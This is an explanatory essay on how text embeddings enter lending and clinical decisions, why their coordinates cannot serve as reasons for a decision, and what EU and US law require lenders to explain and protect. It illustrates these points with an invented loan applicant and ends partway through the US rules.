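# Explaining and protecting text embeddings used as features in high-stakes decisions

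## What text embeddings are and how they enter decisions about people

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines use embeddings to find relevant passages even when the wording differs from the query. A model can also use embeddings to make predictions about a person. A lender can embed an applicant's sentence explaining what a loan is for to estimate the risk of default, a hospital can embed a discharge summary to assign a diagnosis code, and an employer can embed a covering letter to rank an applicant.

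Using text embeddings in decisions about people involves two models. The encoder turns the text into an embedding. The decision model takes the embedding, often with ordinary features such as income, and produces a score or decision about a person, called the affected person. The two models can come from different sources. For example, a lender can use an encoder that a technology company trained on general text, and train only the decision model on its own records.

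### From a sentence to a list of numbers

Suppose a loan applicant writes, in the box for the purpose of the loan: "Consolidating card debt after six months off work for cancer treatment; back full time since March." (The application, the applicant and every figure attached to them are invented.)

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The application has sixteen words and two punctuation marks, so it becomes nineteen tokens if the software splits "Consolidating" in two. The first layer of the encoder, a neural network, then replaces each token with a list of numbers, and the later layers successively transform those lists (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*). In most current encoders, each token's list comes to depend on the tokens around it, so "March" after "since"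 ends up with different numbers from "march" in a text about a demonstration.

At this stage there are nineteen lists, one per token, and a longer text would have more. A decision model needs the same number of inputs for every applicant, so a last step, pooling, merges the lists into one. A common method is to average them. If h₁ to hₙ are the lists for the n tokens, the embedding is

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

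Some encoders instead take the largest value at each position, or keep only the final token's list. The resulting embedding is the same size for a one-line note and a ten-page letter. Each number is a coordinate, and encoders commonly produce 768, 1,024 or 1,536 coordinates. After averaging, the word "cancer" has shifted all the coordinates a little and has no separate place in the embedding.

A list of numbers also has a length in the geometric sense, which has nothing to do with how many coordinates there are. It is the length of an arrow drawn from zero to the point that the coordinates describe: |e| = √(e₁² + e₂² + … ). Cosine similarity, the standard way to compare two embeddings, takes this length out of the comparison. It multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and divides by the two lengths:

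cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … ) / (|a| × |b|)

The value is 1 when the two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

This toy example uses three invented coordinates instead of 768. The cancer patient's application above gets (0.6, 0.7, −0.2). A second applicant writes "Paying down my Visa balance; I was ill last year and have returned to my job" and gets (0.5, 0.8, −0.1). A third writes "Money for six months of van repairs; work has been slow since March" and gets (0.7, −0.3, 0.5). The cosine similarity between the cancer patient's text and the Visa text is 0.88 / (0.943 × 0.949), or about 0.98. The cancer patient's text and the van text have a cosine similarity of about 0.13.

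Word counts would rank these in the opposite order. A word count is a list of how many times each word in the vocabulary occurs in a text. The application and the Visa text have no words in common, so the cosine similarity of their word counts is 0. The application and the van text share "for", "six", "months", "work", "since" and "March", which gives a similarity of 0.42. Opitz and colleagues note that word counts in general are very transparent, but cannot match paraphrases and do relatively poorly on standard benchmarks.

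Each entry in the word count is labeled with a word. The entry for "cancer" holds a 1, and anyone with access can find that entry, look up the weight that the decision model attaches to it, or delete it. An embedding is dense, meaning that nearly every number in it is non-zero, and none of its numbers has an assigned meaning.

The decision model comes last. A lender trains it on past loans whose outcome is known. In its simplest form the model multiplies every coordinate and every ordinary feature by a weight and adds up the results:

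probability of default = σ(w₀ + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … )

The e's are the coordinates, the x's are features such as income and existing debt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that best fit the past outcomes. In practice, a small neural network or a large collection of decision trees often replaces the weighted sum, but the inputs stay the same.

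### Financial and sensitive content in one sentence

The invented application is short, and its financial and medical content are hard to pull apart.

| Words | Bearing on the loan | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| "Consolidating card debt" | Purpose of the loan, existing debts | Ordinary financial information |
| "after six months off work" | A gap in income | Partial: a gap this long hints at illness, childbirth or dismissal |
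| "for cancer treatment" | Accounts for the gap | High: a diagnosis |
| "back full time since March" | Income has resumed | Low by itself |

A lender with a legitimate interest in only the first, second and fourth phrases also receives the third, and the encoder combines all four into one list of numbers.

Anyone who builds or audits such a system therefore faces two demands. If the lender refuses the loan, the applicant needs a reason that is true of how the decision was made and specific enough for her to check, dispute or act on. The lender also has to protect what the text says, including in the embedding it stores and in any explanation that its staff or the applicant's relatives might see. These demands can conflict. If the phrase about cancer did raise her score, giving her the accurate reason means putting the diagnosis in the explanation.

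### Ways into the decision

The most direct way to use a text embedding is to add its coordinates as features alongside income and credit history. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this for small-business loans. One of its models combines 768 coordinates from BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018, with 18 conventional variables.

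Hospitals could use the same arrangement. In *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings*, Xu and Dray (2025) used six ready-made encoders, which they left unchanged, to embed 329,161 discharge summaries from a public, de-identified American database. Small neural networks then assigned diagnosis codes from the embeddings, which had 768 to 1,536 coordinates. The choice of encoder affected accuracy far more than the complexity of the network. The design is meant for hospitals that cannot pool their records. Each would compute embeddings on its own machines and share only the training of the small network. Xu and Dray count the embedding itself as a layer of privacy because they assume nobody could practically rebuild the text from it, but research on recovering text from embeddings puts that assumption in doubt. The study simulated twenty sites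 with one dataset, and no hospital used the output on patients.

A lender can also condense the text to a single number before it reaches the decision model. In *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo (2024) added a few layers on top of BERT's 768 coordinates and trained them to output a value between 0 and 1, the risk of default estimated from the text alone. The decision model then used that value alongside eight ordinary variables. A credit officer can see that the text score was 0.69 and that it pushed the risk up, but still cannot say what in the text produced the score. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo concede that this opacity hinders real-world use of their method.

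Embeddings can also influence a decision through search, without entering any formula. The system stores the embeddings of past cases, compares each with the embedding of a new case by cosine similarity, and returns the closest cases. *Transaction Foundation Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Financial Transaction Data* (2026) tests a setup of this kind on anti-money-laundering data. It compares five text encoders with one encoder built for card transactions. Each encoder retrieves account records relevant to a question, and a small language model answers the question from those records.

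A lender could do the same with loan applications. Suppose the software shows a loan officer the five past applications closest to the cancer patient's, and two of those borrowers defaulted (the figures are invented). The officer makes the decision, and the software only finds similar cases. But if those five texts are close because they also mention illness, the officer is judging the applicant by the repayment record of other sick people, a comparison nobody chose.

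### How much text improves credit prediction

If text did not help predict default, lenders could leave it out and avoid all of this, so the size of the gain matters. Researchers were analysing loan descriptions well before embeddings, using measures such as spelling errors, text length and emotional words. According to the literature review in *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026), BERT-type encoders were first used to predict default only in 2021, and there is growing evidence that text adds useful information to the usual data.

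The study by Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo most closely matches the invented application, because the borrowers wrote the texts themselves. It uses public data from Lending Club, an American platform where individuals lent to other individuals. Of about 1.35 million loans with a known outcome, 119,101 came with a description, written between 2008 and 2014. Half of the descriptions had 24 words or fewer, and 15.27% of the loans defaulted. The decision model was XGBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The researchers trained it once on eight ordinary variables (income, debt ratio, loan amount, credit score, length of employment, purpose, home ownership and state) and once with the text score added. They made sure BERT never scored a description it had trained on, because that would have inflated the result.

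Adding text raised the main measure, balanced accuracy, from 0.6154 to 0.6187. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of defaulters classified correctly and the share of repayers classified correctly. AUC rose from 0.6575 to 0.6644. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference is statistically significant but small, since the model with text ranks about seven more of every thousand such pairs correctly.

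The data may understate how well text can predict repayment. They contain only loans that Lending Club had approved, so the worst applications, where a description might have been most informative, are missing. But the text score on its own reached an AUC of only 0.5714, and some of the scores look odd. Four of the five descriptions with the highest risk scores belonged to people who repaid, including the highest-scoring one, from someone who was getting divorced and needed furniture for a new apartment.

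Although the average gain from adding text is small, the text can decide individual cases, some of which involve matters as private as cancer. One borrower wanted to pay off a card used to buy a prosthetic limb that an insurer would not cover. The model without text wrongly predicted default, while the model with text correctly predicted repayment. Another borrower had fallen three months behind after a mother's funeral, and the text score outweighed the other variables and correctly changed the prediction to default. Private details can evidently accompany either a better or a worse score, though the study cannot tell whether the limb and the funeral affected the scores or something else in those texts did. Deleting every sensitive phrase would therefore not always favour the applicant.

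*Credit Default Prediction from User-Generated Text*, Kriebel and Stitz's separate analysis of Lending Club texts, also finds that even short descriptions improve predictions significantly. Deep learning beat the other ways of using text in almost all their comparisons, but models built on word frequencies or topics also picked up credit-relevant information, so some of the gain is available from features that have names. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo test this weakly, because they compare BERT with only four surface measures: word count, readability, positive or negative tone, and subjectivity.

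Wu and colleagues report larger gains from a much smaller dataset. A Chinese bank gave them data on 2,460 short-term loans to small businesses from 2008 and 2009, of which 60 defaulted. The loan officers, not the borrowers, wrote the texts after visiting each business. In early 2023 the researchers also had ChatGPT rewrite each officer's note as a list of factors for and against repayment. They then trained small neural networks on the 18 conventional variables, either alone or with embeddings of the officer's note or ChatGPT's version. The table gives results for BERT and for Ada-002, an OpenAI encoder whose embeddings have 1,536 coordinates. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the rare defaulters while flagging fewer good borrowers. At this default rate, guessing would score about 0.02.

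| Inputs | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| 18 conventional variables | 0.616 | 0.086 |
| Plus officer's text, BERT | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| Plus ChatGPT's version, BERT | 0.710 | 0.099 |
| Plus officer's text, Ada-002 | 0.689 | 0.238 |
| Plus ChatGPT's version, Ada-002 | 0.695 | 0.118 |

Text helps on both measures, whichever version the model gets. Which version is better depends on what the bank wants. ChatGPT's rewrites sort the whole pool of borrowers better, while the officers' own words are about twice as good at picking out the defaulters. Profit estimates show the same split: if the bank rejects fewer than about 70 of the 738 borrowers in the test set, it does better with the officers' notes, and beyond that mostly with the rewrites. Wu and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT softens the language about the worst risks. (Their analysis of single words, with a method called LIME,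 suggests that the same word can count for or against a borrower depending on its context.)

I would not put much weight on the second decimal here.

The test set contains only about 18 defaulters. The paper's narrow confidence intervals (0.665 to 0.670 for the officer's text with BERT) are for an average over 5,000 resampled tests, so they are a poor guide to how much the result would change with a different 18 defaulters.

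The rewriting also makes explanation harder. In the paper's printed example, ChatGPT says a borrower has a "stable social status", which the printed extract of the officer's note does not mention. An embedding of ChatGPT's text would encode a claim about the borrower that perhaps no human made.

Not every study finds a gain. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo cite earlier work on two European platforms in which features of the text influenced whether a loan was funded but not whether the borrower defaulted. Overall, the evidence suggests a real improvement that is marginal to moderate, and the best-powered study found a marginal one. Both credit studies used encoders that are now old, so a current one may well do better.

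### Research and deployment

The two credit studies used only past loans. The clearest confirmed deployment is at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, whose model nuFormer is described by Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) in *Your Spending Needs Attention*. nuFormer computes an embedding from a customer's sequence of transactions, each with an amount, a date and a text description, and the system combines it with conventional features to predict default. The bank rolled it out to all customers in one market, more than 100 million people, and reports a relative AUC improvement of 1.25%. Nu's *CTO details AI transformation strategy built on data* (2026) confirms that the model is live in the company's largest credit segment in Brazil and is expanding to personal loans, Mexico and Colombia.

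The text NuFormer processes comes from payment descriptions, not from an applicant's account of her life. But a description that names an oncology clinic would be nearly as revealing as the sentence in the invented application.

The word "deployment" needs some care in this literature. *LendNova* (Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates coded credit-bureau records into plain English, embeds the text and predicts default from it. The researchers describe it as the first practical deployment of language models for this kind of credit risk modelling at industrial scale, but the evaluation they report uses historical records of Canadian customers who opened credit cards before September 2018.

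Supervisors have published a little about how banks use AI. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises what 13 banks said about their own systems. Ten used AI for credit scoring, and none reported using generative AI for it. Humans generally made the final decision, except on small retail loans, which banks often automate. At some banks, "human in the loop" meant only that someone would explain the decision to a customer who asked.

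*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) adds that the banks mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring, and warns against generalising from so small a sample. Neither document mentions text embeddings. This is only weak evidence that the banks don't use them, because a decision-tree model can take a text score as an input, as in the Lending Club study, and a summary this general would not show it. None of these sources documents a lender that scores applicants on an embedding of their own written explanation, so an applicant could not learn from them whether any lender does.

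## Why the numbers in an embedding cannot serve as reasons

A lender can easily give reasons for the decisions of a credit model built on ordinary features. If low income raised an applicant's estimated risk, the lender can tell her so, and she can respond with a payslip. A linear model weights the coordinates of an embedding just as it weights income, so a lender could list the coordinates that contributed most as its reasons. The contributions would be calculated correctly, but the list would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, and endless other choices would let the lender reach the same decisions with different lists.

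### The rotation argument

In a linear score, the text contributes w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …, or w·e for short, alongside the terms for income and the other ordinary features.

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, e = (0.6, 0.8), and the weights are w = (2, −1). Coordinate 1 contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and coordinate 2 contributes −1 × 0.8 = −0.8, for a total score of 0.4. A higher score means a higher risk of default, so coordinate 1 seems to count against the applicant and coordinate 2 in her favour.

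Now rotate both e and w by 45 degrees anticlockwise, which moves any point (x, y) to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, before | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
| Weights, before | 2 | −1 | |
| Contributions, before | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Embedding, after | −0.141 | 0.990 | |
| Weights, after | 2.121 | 0.707 | |
| Contributions, after | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

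The total is the same, but the two coordinates' contributions have switched signs. The rotation leaves every other applicant's total unchanged too, so the lender could replace one system with the other without changing any decisions. Depending on the angle of rotation, coordinate 1 can contribute anything from −0.92 to 1.32, with coordinate 2 making up the difference, and at one angle coordinate 1 contributes the entire 0.4.

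Applying any rotation matrix Q to both w and e leaves their dot product unchanged, because QᵀQ = I and so (Qw)·(Qe) = wᵀQᵀQe = w·e. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (Papageorgiou, 2026) proves this for embeddings of categories rather than texts, and concludes that interpretation should not rest on specific coordinate values. Rotation also preserves lengths and angles, so cosine similarities stay the same and a search returns the same past cases. The problem is older than neural networks. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) recounts that statisticians met it in factor analysis, where rotated factors fit the data equally well and the analyst must choose a rotation on other grounds.

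### What the argument leaves open

A linear model can work well whether or not the coordinates mean anything, but this does not prove that they are meaningless. A real encoder has one particular set of axes, and several steps in building the encoder or the decision model treat those axes as special.

Developers commonly train neural networks with Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight, so the choice of axes can affect training. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, started two copies of a language model that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside their attention layers. The copies diverged at the first step under Adam but not under plain gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) attributes the abnormally large values in a few coordinates of language models to optimisers of this type, and reports that having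 the optimiser work in rotated axes eliminates most of them.

Some encoders favour certain axes by design. Matryoshka training, used for Qwen3-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma, rewards an encoder for embeddings that still work after the last numbers are removed. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) compares encoders trained with and without it, and reports that the Matryoshka versions varied much more in their early coordinates.

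Normalisation also depends on the choice of axes if it rescales each coordinate by its own spread, but not if it divides the embedding by its length. A sparsity penalty, which pushes weights towards zero by penalising the sum of their absolute values, depends on the axes too. In the example, that sum is 3 before the rotation and 2.83 after it, so the penalty is lower for the rotated version even though the predictions are identical. The dependence is most visible in decision trees, because each branch compares a single coordinate with a threshold. After a rotation, the same boundary runs diagonally, and the tree can only approximate it with many small steps.

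*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes that training singles out a "privileged basis" and warns that concepts often don't line up even with these axes. Someone has to look at the embedded texts to find out whether a given coordinate means something.

### Mixed coordinates, scattered concepts

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) embedded 624,712 sentences from four collections and read the ten sentences that scored highest on a given coordinate. For coordinate 221 of 768, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages opened with a date, and those from a collection of novels were mostly about people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Across the collections, the 25 coordinates they examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns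 each.

They also tested random directions, each of which combines all the coordinates. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern for 80% of the coordinates and 82% of the random directions. In this encoder, then, the coordinates were no more meaningful than random directions, a result that the rotation argument allows but could not establish. The coordinates did have a little stable meaning. In about 6% of the word-coordinate pairs tested, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer along the coordinate in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Based on the rates in each collection alone, chance would produce about 3%.

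Coordinate 221 may be consistent on loan applications for a while, and a lender might argue that this is enough. But the pattern comes from the ten most extreme texts, and most applicants' texts lie in the middle, where a coordinate's value may have little to do with that pattern. A new loan product or group of applicants could also change what the extreme texts have in common.

One cause of mixing is that the coordinate axes don't line up with the directions of the concepts. Suppose a text about illness gets the embedding (0.71, 0.71) and a text about debt gets (−0.71, 0.71). The two directions are at right angles, so the encoder keeps the concepts fully distinct, yet coordinate 2 is 0.71 for both. Rotating the embeddings by 45 degrees would give each concept its own coordinate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 45-degree case to show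 that mixing can be a property of the coordinate system, with no information lost.

Rotation cannot give every concept its own coordinate when there are more concepts than coordinates. A 768-coordinate embedding can have at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, and language models represent far more features than they have dimensions, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). Some concepts must therefore overlap, whatever the rotation. Networks can tolerate this overlap because any one text involves only a few of the concepts. Sparse autoencoders use this sparsity to separate them.

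Conversely, one concept can occupy many coordinates. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) deleted coordinates from six encoders and measured performance on 26 search and classification tasks. Deleting a random half reduced performance by less than 10%. In one encoder, E5-large, deleting any single one of the 1,024 coordinates changed the average classification score by less than 0.001, and for 430 of them the score rose. These are averages, so deleting coordinates could still flip the decision for an applicant close to the cut-off.

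"Coordinate 15" is a weak reason for a decision, because a model trained on a half of the coordinates that excludes it could do nearly as well.

### What averaging does to the words

Pooling combines the vectors for a text's tokens into one embedding, which breaks the link between the embedding's numbers and the words. For example, the embedding (0.6, 0.8) is the average of the token vectors (1.0, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.4), but also of (0.5, 1.1) and (0.7, 0.5), so nobody can tell from the embedding alone which pair produced it.

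A developer who keeps the token lists can do better, because the score of a linear model splits exactly:

w·e = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n

With the weights (2, −1), the first pair of tokens contributes 0.9 and −0.5, which again add up to 0.4, and rotation does not change these shares. But the shares belong to positions in the encoder's last layer, where the list at "treatment" also carries information from "cancer" and "six months off work". Opitz and colleagues caution that this mixing can obscure what each input word contributed. Other methods, such as Shapley values computed over words, start from the text.

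### Ten coordinates and a claim of transparency

*LLM-Augmented Symptom Analysis for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction* (Yang, Men and colleagues, 2025) ranks embedding coordinates as an aid to interpretation. The researchers took twenty synthetic descriptions of symptoms such as chest pain and breathlessness, which specialists had labelled high or low risk, and embedded them with Bio_ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical text. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, to predict the label from the 768 coordinates. They then ranked the coordinates by mean decrease in impurity. Impurity measures how mixed the labels are within a group of texts, and a coordinate ranks higher the more that splits on it reduce this mixing. A bar chart shows the top ten.

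Yang and colleagues concede that the coordinates have no direct clinical meaning, but write that they "provide a great deal of transparency". That could be true in a narrow sense, since the chart shows whether the forest relies on a few coordinates or many, which a developer might want to know. It does not show what any of the ten coordinates measures, or whether a high value raises or lowers the risk. It also describes the forest as a whole, so it would be the same for every patient. The paper lists "black-box embeddings" among its limitations.

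Even the narrow sense requires a ranking that reflects more than chance, and the study is far too small to establish one. Its training set was 70% of twenty texts, or fourteen. If half of those were high-risk, about six out of 768 coordinates filled with random numbers would sort at least thirteen of the fourteen correctly, so a top ten could consist largely of coordinates that ranked highly by chance. The reported accuracy of 85.7% doesn't support the ranking, because no number of correct answers out of six test texts gives that figure, and the paper labels its results "simulated". Three cardiologists rated the predictions 4.3 out of 5 on average, but they judged only the symptom descriptions and the predicted risks, so their ratings are not evidence for the chart.

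### Sums that are right and useless

A better-known tool is SHAP, a feature attribution method, which means that it assigns each part of the input a share of the model's output. SHAP adds the features to the calculation one at a time, in every possible order, and each feature's share is the average change in the output when it is added. The shares always add up to the difference between the model's output for a given person and its average output. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* cites this property, called local accuracy, as one of the guarantees that make SHAP suitable for credit scoring.

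Local accuracy constrains only the sum of the SHAP shares. For a linear model, the usual SHAP share of a coordinate is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the average embedding in the example is (0, 0), the shares are 1.2 and −0.8 before the rotation and −0.3 and 0.7 after it. Both pairs sum to 0.4, so both satisfy local accuracy.

Patro, Subhadarsani and Badam (2026) illustrate the problem at a realistic scale in *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction*. They used records of 101,766 hospital stays, compressed Bio_ClinicalBERT embeddings of the notes to 32 numbers, and trained a tree-based model on those numbers and the ordinary features. Two of the fifteen most influential features are named "bert_dim_15" and "bert_dim_29", with no indication of what either represents. The chart for one low-risk patient shows nine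 individual contributions and combines the rest in a bar labelled "702 other features".

Software had generated every note from the structured record, which makes it hard to accept Patro and colleagues' view that the ranking confirms a signal in the notes that the record lacks. The full model also ranked patients slightly worse than the ordinary features did alone, with an AUC of 0.638 against 0.648, although at its chosen threshold it caught more readmissions but also raised more false alarms. A number can have a large SHAP share because it moves the model's output, without improving the prediction.

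Compressing the embedding first does not guarantee features that people can name either. In *Reciprocal Co-Training (RCT)* (2026), the most influential feature in one model of relapse is "CBERT PC1". This is the direction along which the embeddings varied most, and it need not correspond to any meaningful concept.

Adding up the shares of all the coordinates gives one figure for the text, but it doesn't show which parts of the text affected the score. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026) uses this kind of sum for job advertisements, totalling SHAP values within each category of features. For a linear model, the sum doesn't depend on rotation: the text contributes 0.4 whichever axes the lender uses, which multiplies the odds of default by about 1.5. But an applicant whose score rose because she mentioned card debt and another whose score rose because she mentioned six months off work could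 both receive the message "Your text: +0.4". Neither could tell whether the model had misread her, or what to correct.

### Who can use which numbers

Coordinate values are most useful to developers. A coordinate that suddenly becomes constant after a software update points to a fault, and one that never helps may be worth dropping. To find deeper faults, developers also need concepts. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) broke embeddings of scans, radiology reports and laboratory results into thousands of separate features. Some of them detected tubes, drains and traces of surgery, which could distort predictions made from the whole embedding. A developer would want to know that a model predicts disease partly from a drain, and a list of influential coordinates would not reveal this.

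The summed text contribution is useful to an auditor, who has to judge the system over many decisions. The auditor can set it to its average value and count how many refusals would have been approvals, then compare applicants who mention illness with those who do not. This requires access to the original texts and the exact versions of both models, because after a change of encoder "coordinate 15" measures something different and nobody can check an old explanation against the new system. The auditor also has to distinguish claims about the model from claims about people. *CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-risk system, treats SHAP values as evidence about the model and not as independent causal claims about how borrowers behave.

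The affected person is dealing with one decision and usually has no access to any of this. She needs a statement in words that is true of her own case. The invented applicant might be told that the six-month gap in her income raised her estimated risk, and that her return to full-time work lowered it by less. She could respond with payslips since March, or point out that the cause of the gap is now over.

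## What the law requires to be explained and protected

Both the European Union and the United States give a refused loan applicant a right to reasons. An American lender must give her the principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them, whether a computer or a loan officer made the decision. The EU's best-developed right applies to automated decisions and lets her ask how the system used her personal data. EU law also limits what the lender may do with that data, which for the invented applicant includes the cancer diagnosis in her one sentence.

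### A refused phone contract

The leading EU judgment concerns a mobile phone operator that refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, but the company claimed trade secrecy. It had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

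An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK was entitled to more information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had already provided enough. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert said it should give her the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. It should also list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

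The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that this includes a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Complexity does not excuse a company from providing this explanation.

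The purpose of the right determines how much the company must explain. Someone facing an automated decision can state her point of view and contest the result. To do either well, she needs to understand the reasons, so she must be able to tell which of her data the system used. The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have led to a different result, but they did not require one.

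The word "actually" means that the explanation must describe the calculation that was used, not a plausible alternative. If the profile sent to the phone operator differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had arrived at the one it sent. A lender that uses text embeddings has the same duty. It must explain what its encoder and decision model did with this applicant's sentence, even if another account of her creditworthiness sounds reasonable.

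Trade secrets and other people's personal data can limit what the applicant sees, but a data protection authority or a court decides how much to disclose. If the company believes an explanation would expose either, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires it to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. The Court of Justice also held that EU law does not allow a general rule like Austria's, which denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. For the lender, the disputed material might be the decision model's weights, or past borrowers' applications if the system retrieves similar cases.

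### When a score counts as a decision

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. But many lenders buy scores from another company, and the lender and the score provider can then each claim that the other makes the decision.

The same court dealt with this in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, C-634/21, in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a woman's probability of repaying, and a bank refused her a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise she would have found nobody to explain the score, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

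Suppose a vendor reads the invented applicant's text and returns an estimate of her default risk. Under *SCHUFA*, the vendor makes the decision if the lender draws strongly on that estimate. If the vendor returns only 768 coordinates, it has not predicted anything about repayment, so the explanation would presumably have to come from the lender that turns them into a score. Some text scores, like the Lending Club scores described earlier, make little difference to most applications but decide a few. The court did not say whether a lender draws strongly on such a score if the score decided the complainant's own application.

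Human involvement can also make a decision hard to classify. A loan officer who weighs the application and can depart from the score takes the decision outside the "solely automated" category, but one who always approves what the model recommends probably does not. Nor does someone who only explains the result on request, as at some of the banks described earlier, because the explanation comes after the decision.

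Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk AI system's output. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a loan officer's refusal based on a text score could qualify. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, which leaves fully automated refusals mainly to the GDPR.

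The date from which Article 86 binds lenders is less clear. The Act set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is among the remedies in Chapter IX, so a delay confined to Chapter III would not change its date. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a listed system as high-risk is in Chapter III. A lender could argue that Article 86 does not cover any system until that rule applies. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

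If the applicant is right, lenders already owe explanations, but their suppliers do not have to provide the documentation lenders would need for them until December 2027. The postponement does not affect the GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

### The diagnosis inside the embedding

The GDPR treats health data as a special category. A lender may not base a solely automated decision on it unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and the lender must have safeguards in either case. The applicant volunteered her diagnosis in a text box to get the loan, but that is not explicit consent to automated scoring based on it.

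If deleting "for cancer treatment" from an applicant's text changes her score, the lender has a weak case that the decision did not rest on her health, even though its model received only the embedding's coordinates and never a diagnosis. The case is stronger if the score stays the same, but the lender still needs a lawful ground for storing and processing information derived from a health statement.

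The lender cannot delete the diagnosis from the embedding the way it could delete a column from a spreadsheet. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, interprets the court's judgment in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). On the board's reading, a dataset that mixes health data with ordinary data must all be treated as health data if nobody can process the parts separately. Averaging the token lists produces such a mixture, so the special protection would extend to the applicant's whole embedding, including whatever it encodes about her card debt.

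The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, is stricter still. It bars the use of special-category data in assessing a consumer's creditworthiness. An EU lender that feeds free text to an encoder without first removing statements about health therefore risks breaking the law, even if it refuses no one. The directive also gives consumers a right to a clear explanation when the assessment involves automated processing.

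The American counterpart is narrower. The Fair Credit Reporting Act generally prohibits creditors from using medical information to decide who qualifies for credit. It makes exceptions for some financial facts connected to illness, such as a medical debt that the lender treats like any other debt. A six-month gap in income seems to be a financial fact, unlike the diagnosis behind it.

### Principal reasons in the United States

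The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days after receiving a complete application. The reasons a lender gives for a refusal must be specific and include the principal ones. It cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or qualifying score.

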